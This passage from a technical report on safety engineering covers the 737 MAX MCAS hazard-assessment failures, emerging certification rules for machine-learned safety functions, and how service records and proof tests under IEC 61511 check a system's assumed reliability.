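The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When the angle of attack rose too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

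False readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

According to a 2019 NTSB safety recommendation report, Boeing had considered an unwanted activation in its hazard assessment and graded it as major in the normal range of flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the controls, correct the trim and, if necessary, follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Under that grade, Boeing did not have to examine the possible causes in as much detail as for a more severe failure.

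Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. In the accidents, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS and also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to find the cause of the nose-down movement amid these warnings, which made it harder to correct.

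Pilots had little time to respond to MCAS, which moved the tail by about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot responded in four seconds, as FAA guidance assumed, the tail would have moved about 1.1 degrees. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS would have completed its full movement in that time.

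MCAS could also activate repeatedly. When a pilot corrected the trim with the switches on the control column, the software paused, then restarted five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Assessing a single activation could not show how repeated activations would affect a crew.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. It also found that the FAA was not adequately aware of how MCAS worked. During development, Boeing had increased the stabilizer movement at low speed from about 0.6 degrees, and not everyone who relied on the earlier assessment knew of the change.

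A layer-of-protection analysis would have given the pilots less credit. It would usually count a person's response to an alarm as reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, and not at all if the original fault also disrupts the alarm or the diagnosis.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it never moves the tail further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the column. The FAA allowed the aircraft back into service in November 2020. A US law passed the following month requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.

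### Rules for machine-learned safety functions

Conventional software approval depends on tracing each part of the code to a requirement. This works for ACAS Xa, because the standard fixes its lookup table and every unit has to reproduce the same outputs, but not for a neural network that processes camera images, because its millions of parameters have no individual requirements. Authorities also usually check that tests have run every branch of the program, but this shows little about a network that performs nearly the same arithmetic on every image.

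Several bodies are writing rules to fill this gap:

| Document | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposal on trustworthy AI | Sets out how applicants can show that a learned aviation system is safe | Proposed in November 2025, with consultation until February 2026 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Describes a development process for machine learning in aviation products | Still a draft at the end of 2025 |
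| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Explains how functional safety methods could apply to AI | Published in 2024, contains no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Turns that guidance into more specific requirements | Still in development at the end of 2025 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Requires outside assessment of some machine-learned safety components | In force, applies from 20 January 2027 |

EASA's proposal focuses on systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Applicants would define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training and test data cover them. The SAE and EUROCAE draft follows the same approach and covers networks that stop learning before they enter service. Under either document, it is still difficult to show that a set of images represents every road or runway the system will encounter.

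The industrial standards start from a more restrictive position. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI into three classes: AI that engineers can develop under existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods yet exist. It also discusses placing a learned component behind a conventional monitor, the run-time assurance described earlier, so that the reliability claim depends on the monitor.

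The Machinery Regulation is the only binding rule in the table. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but they will need an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers and assessors may disagree about whether this requirement covers a network that engineers freeze before sale, because the network learned its behaviour but does not evolve in use.

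### Evidence from service

TCAS II and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue an RA. A US monitoring programme combines these reports with tracks of nearby aircraft to find out why each RA occurred. According to Katz and colleagues, such records showed how often TCAS II conflicted with ordinary traffic patterns, and ACAS X's developers used them to reduce unwanted alerts.

Monitoring has also found faults in approved equipment. To reduce radio traffic, some TCAS II units track distant aircraft by listening to their broadcasts and begin interrogating them only when they come closer. The switch to interrogation sometimes produced false RAs. Manufacturers issued a correction, and regulators made it compulsory through an airworthiness directive. ICAO then changed the international standard to match. Countries that monitor RAs will have to update their software and train their investigators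 before they can interpret reports from ACAS Xa.

RA reports don't capture missed threats, because a system sends a report only when it issues an RA. The Washington collision produced no RA, so there was no report. Analysts can find missed threats only by searching traffic records for aircraft that came close without an RA.

Plants keep two similar records. A log of demands shows each time the trip had to act, and proof test results show hidden faults. IEC 61511 requires operators to compare both with the assumptions in the original analysis.

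In the worked example, the trip should have to act only when the cooling fails and the operator does not respond, which is 0.01 times a year. Suppose it acts on real high pressure twice in five years. If the assumptions were right, the chance of two or more such events would be about 1 in 800. The likelier explanation is that cooling failures are more common or operators less reliable than the team thought. At the observed rate of 0.4 a year, and with a trip that just meets its 0.5% target, the vessel would rupture

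0.4 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00002 times a year

which is 40 times the target, even though the trip worked perfectly on both occasions. A manager might easily count those two trips as successes.

Proof tests of a single trip provide little evidence about its fault rate, but pooling results from similar trips provides more. If each trip has an assumed rate of 0.0082 dangerous faults a year, a site with 100 similar trips should find about one fault in each annual round of tests. At that rate, four or more faults would turn up in only about 1% of rounds, so finding four is a good reason to doubt the assumed rate.

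Changes to the equipment also require new evidence. IEC 61511 requires engineers to analyse the effect of any modification before making it, then return to the earliest stage of the work that it affects. A new setpoint may require a new hazard analysis, and a slower valve a new margin calculation. Replacing a part with an identical one needs only a test. In aviation, the holder of a US equipment approval may make minor design changes but must submit a new application for a major one.

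A change in the equipment's surroundings is harder to notice than a change in the equipment itself. US process safety rules partly address this by requiring covered plants to revalidate each hazard analysis at least every five years. The approval chain for collision avoidance sets no comparable deadline for reviewing altitude limits, and those in TCAS II outlasted the transponder problem that had justified them. The committee text of the ALERT Act would require one review, giving the FAA 180 days to weigh the hazards and benefits of lower limits for ACAS Xa.
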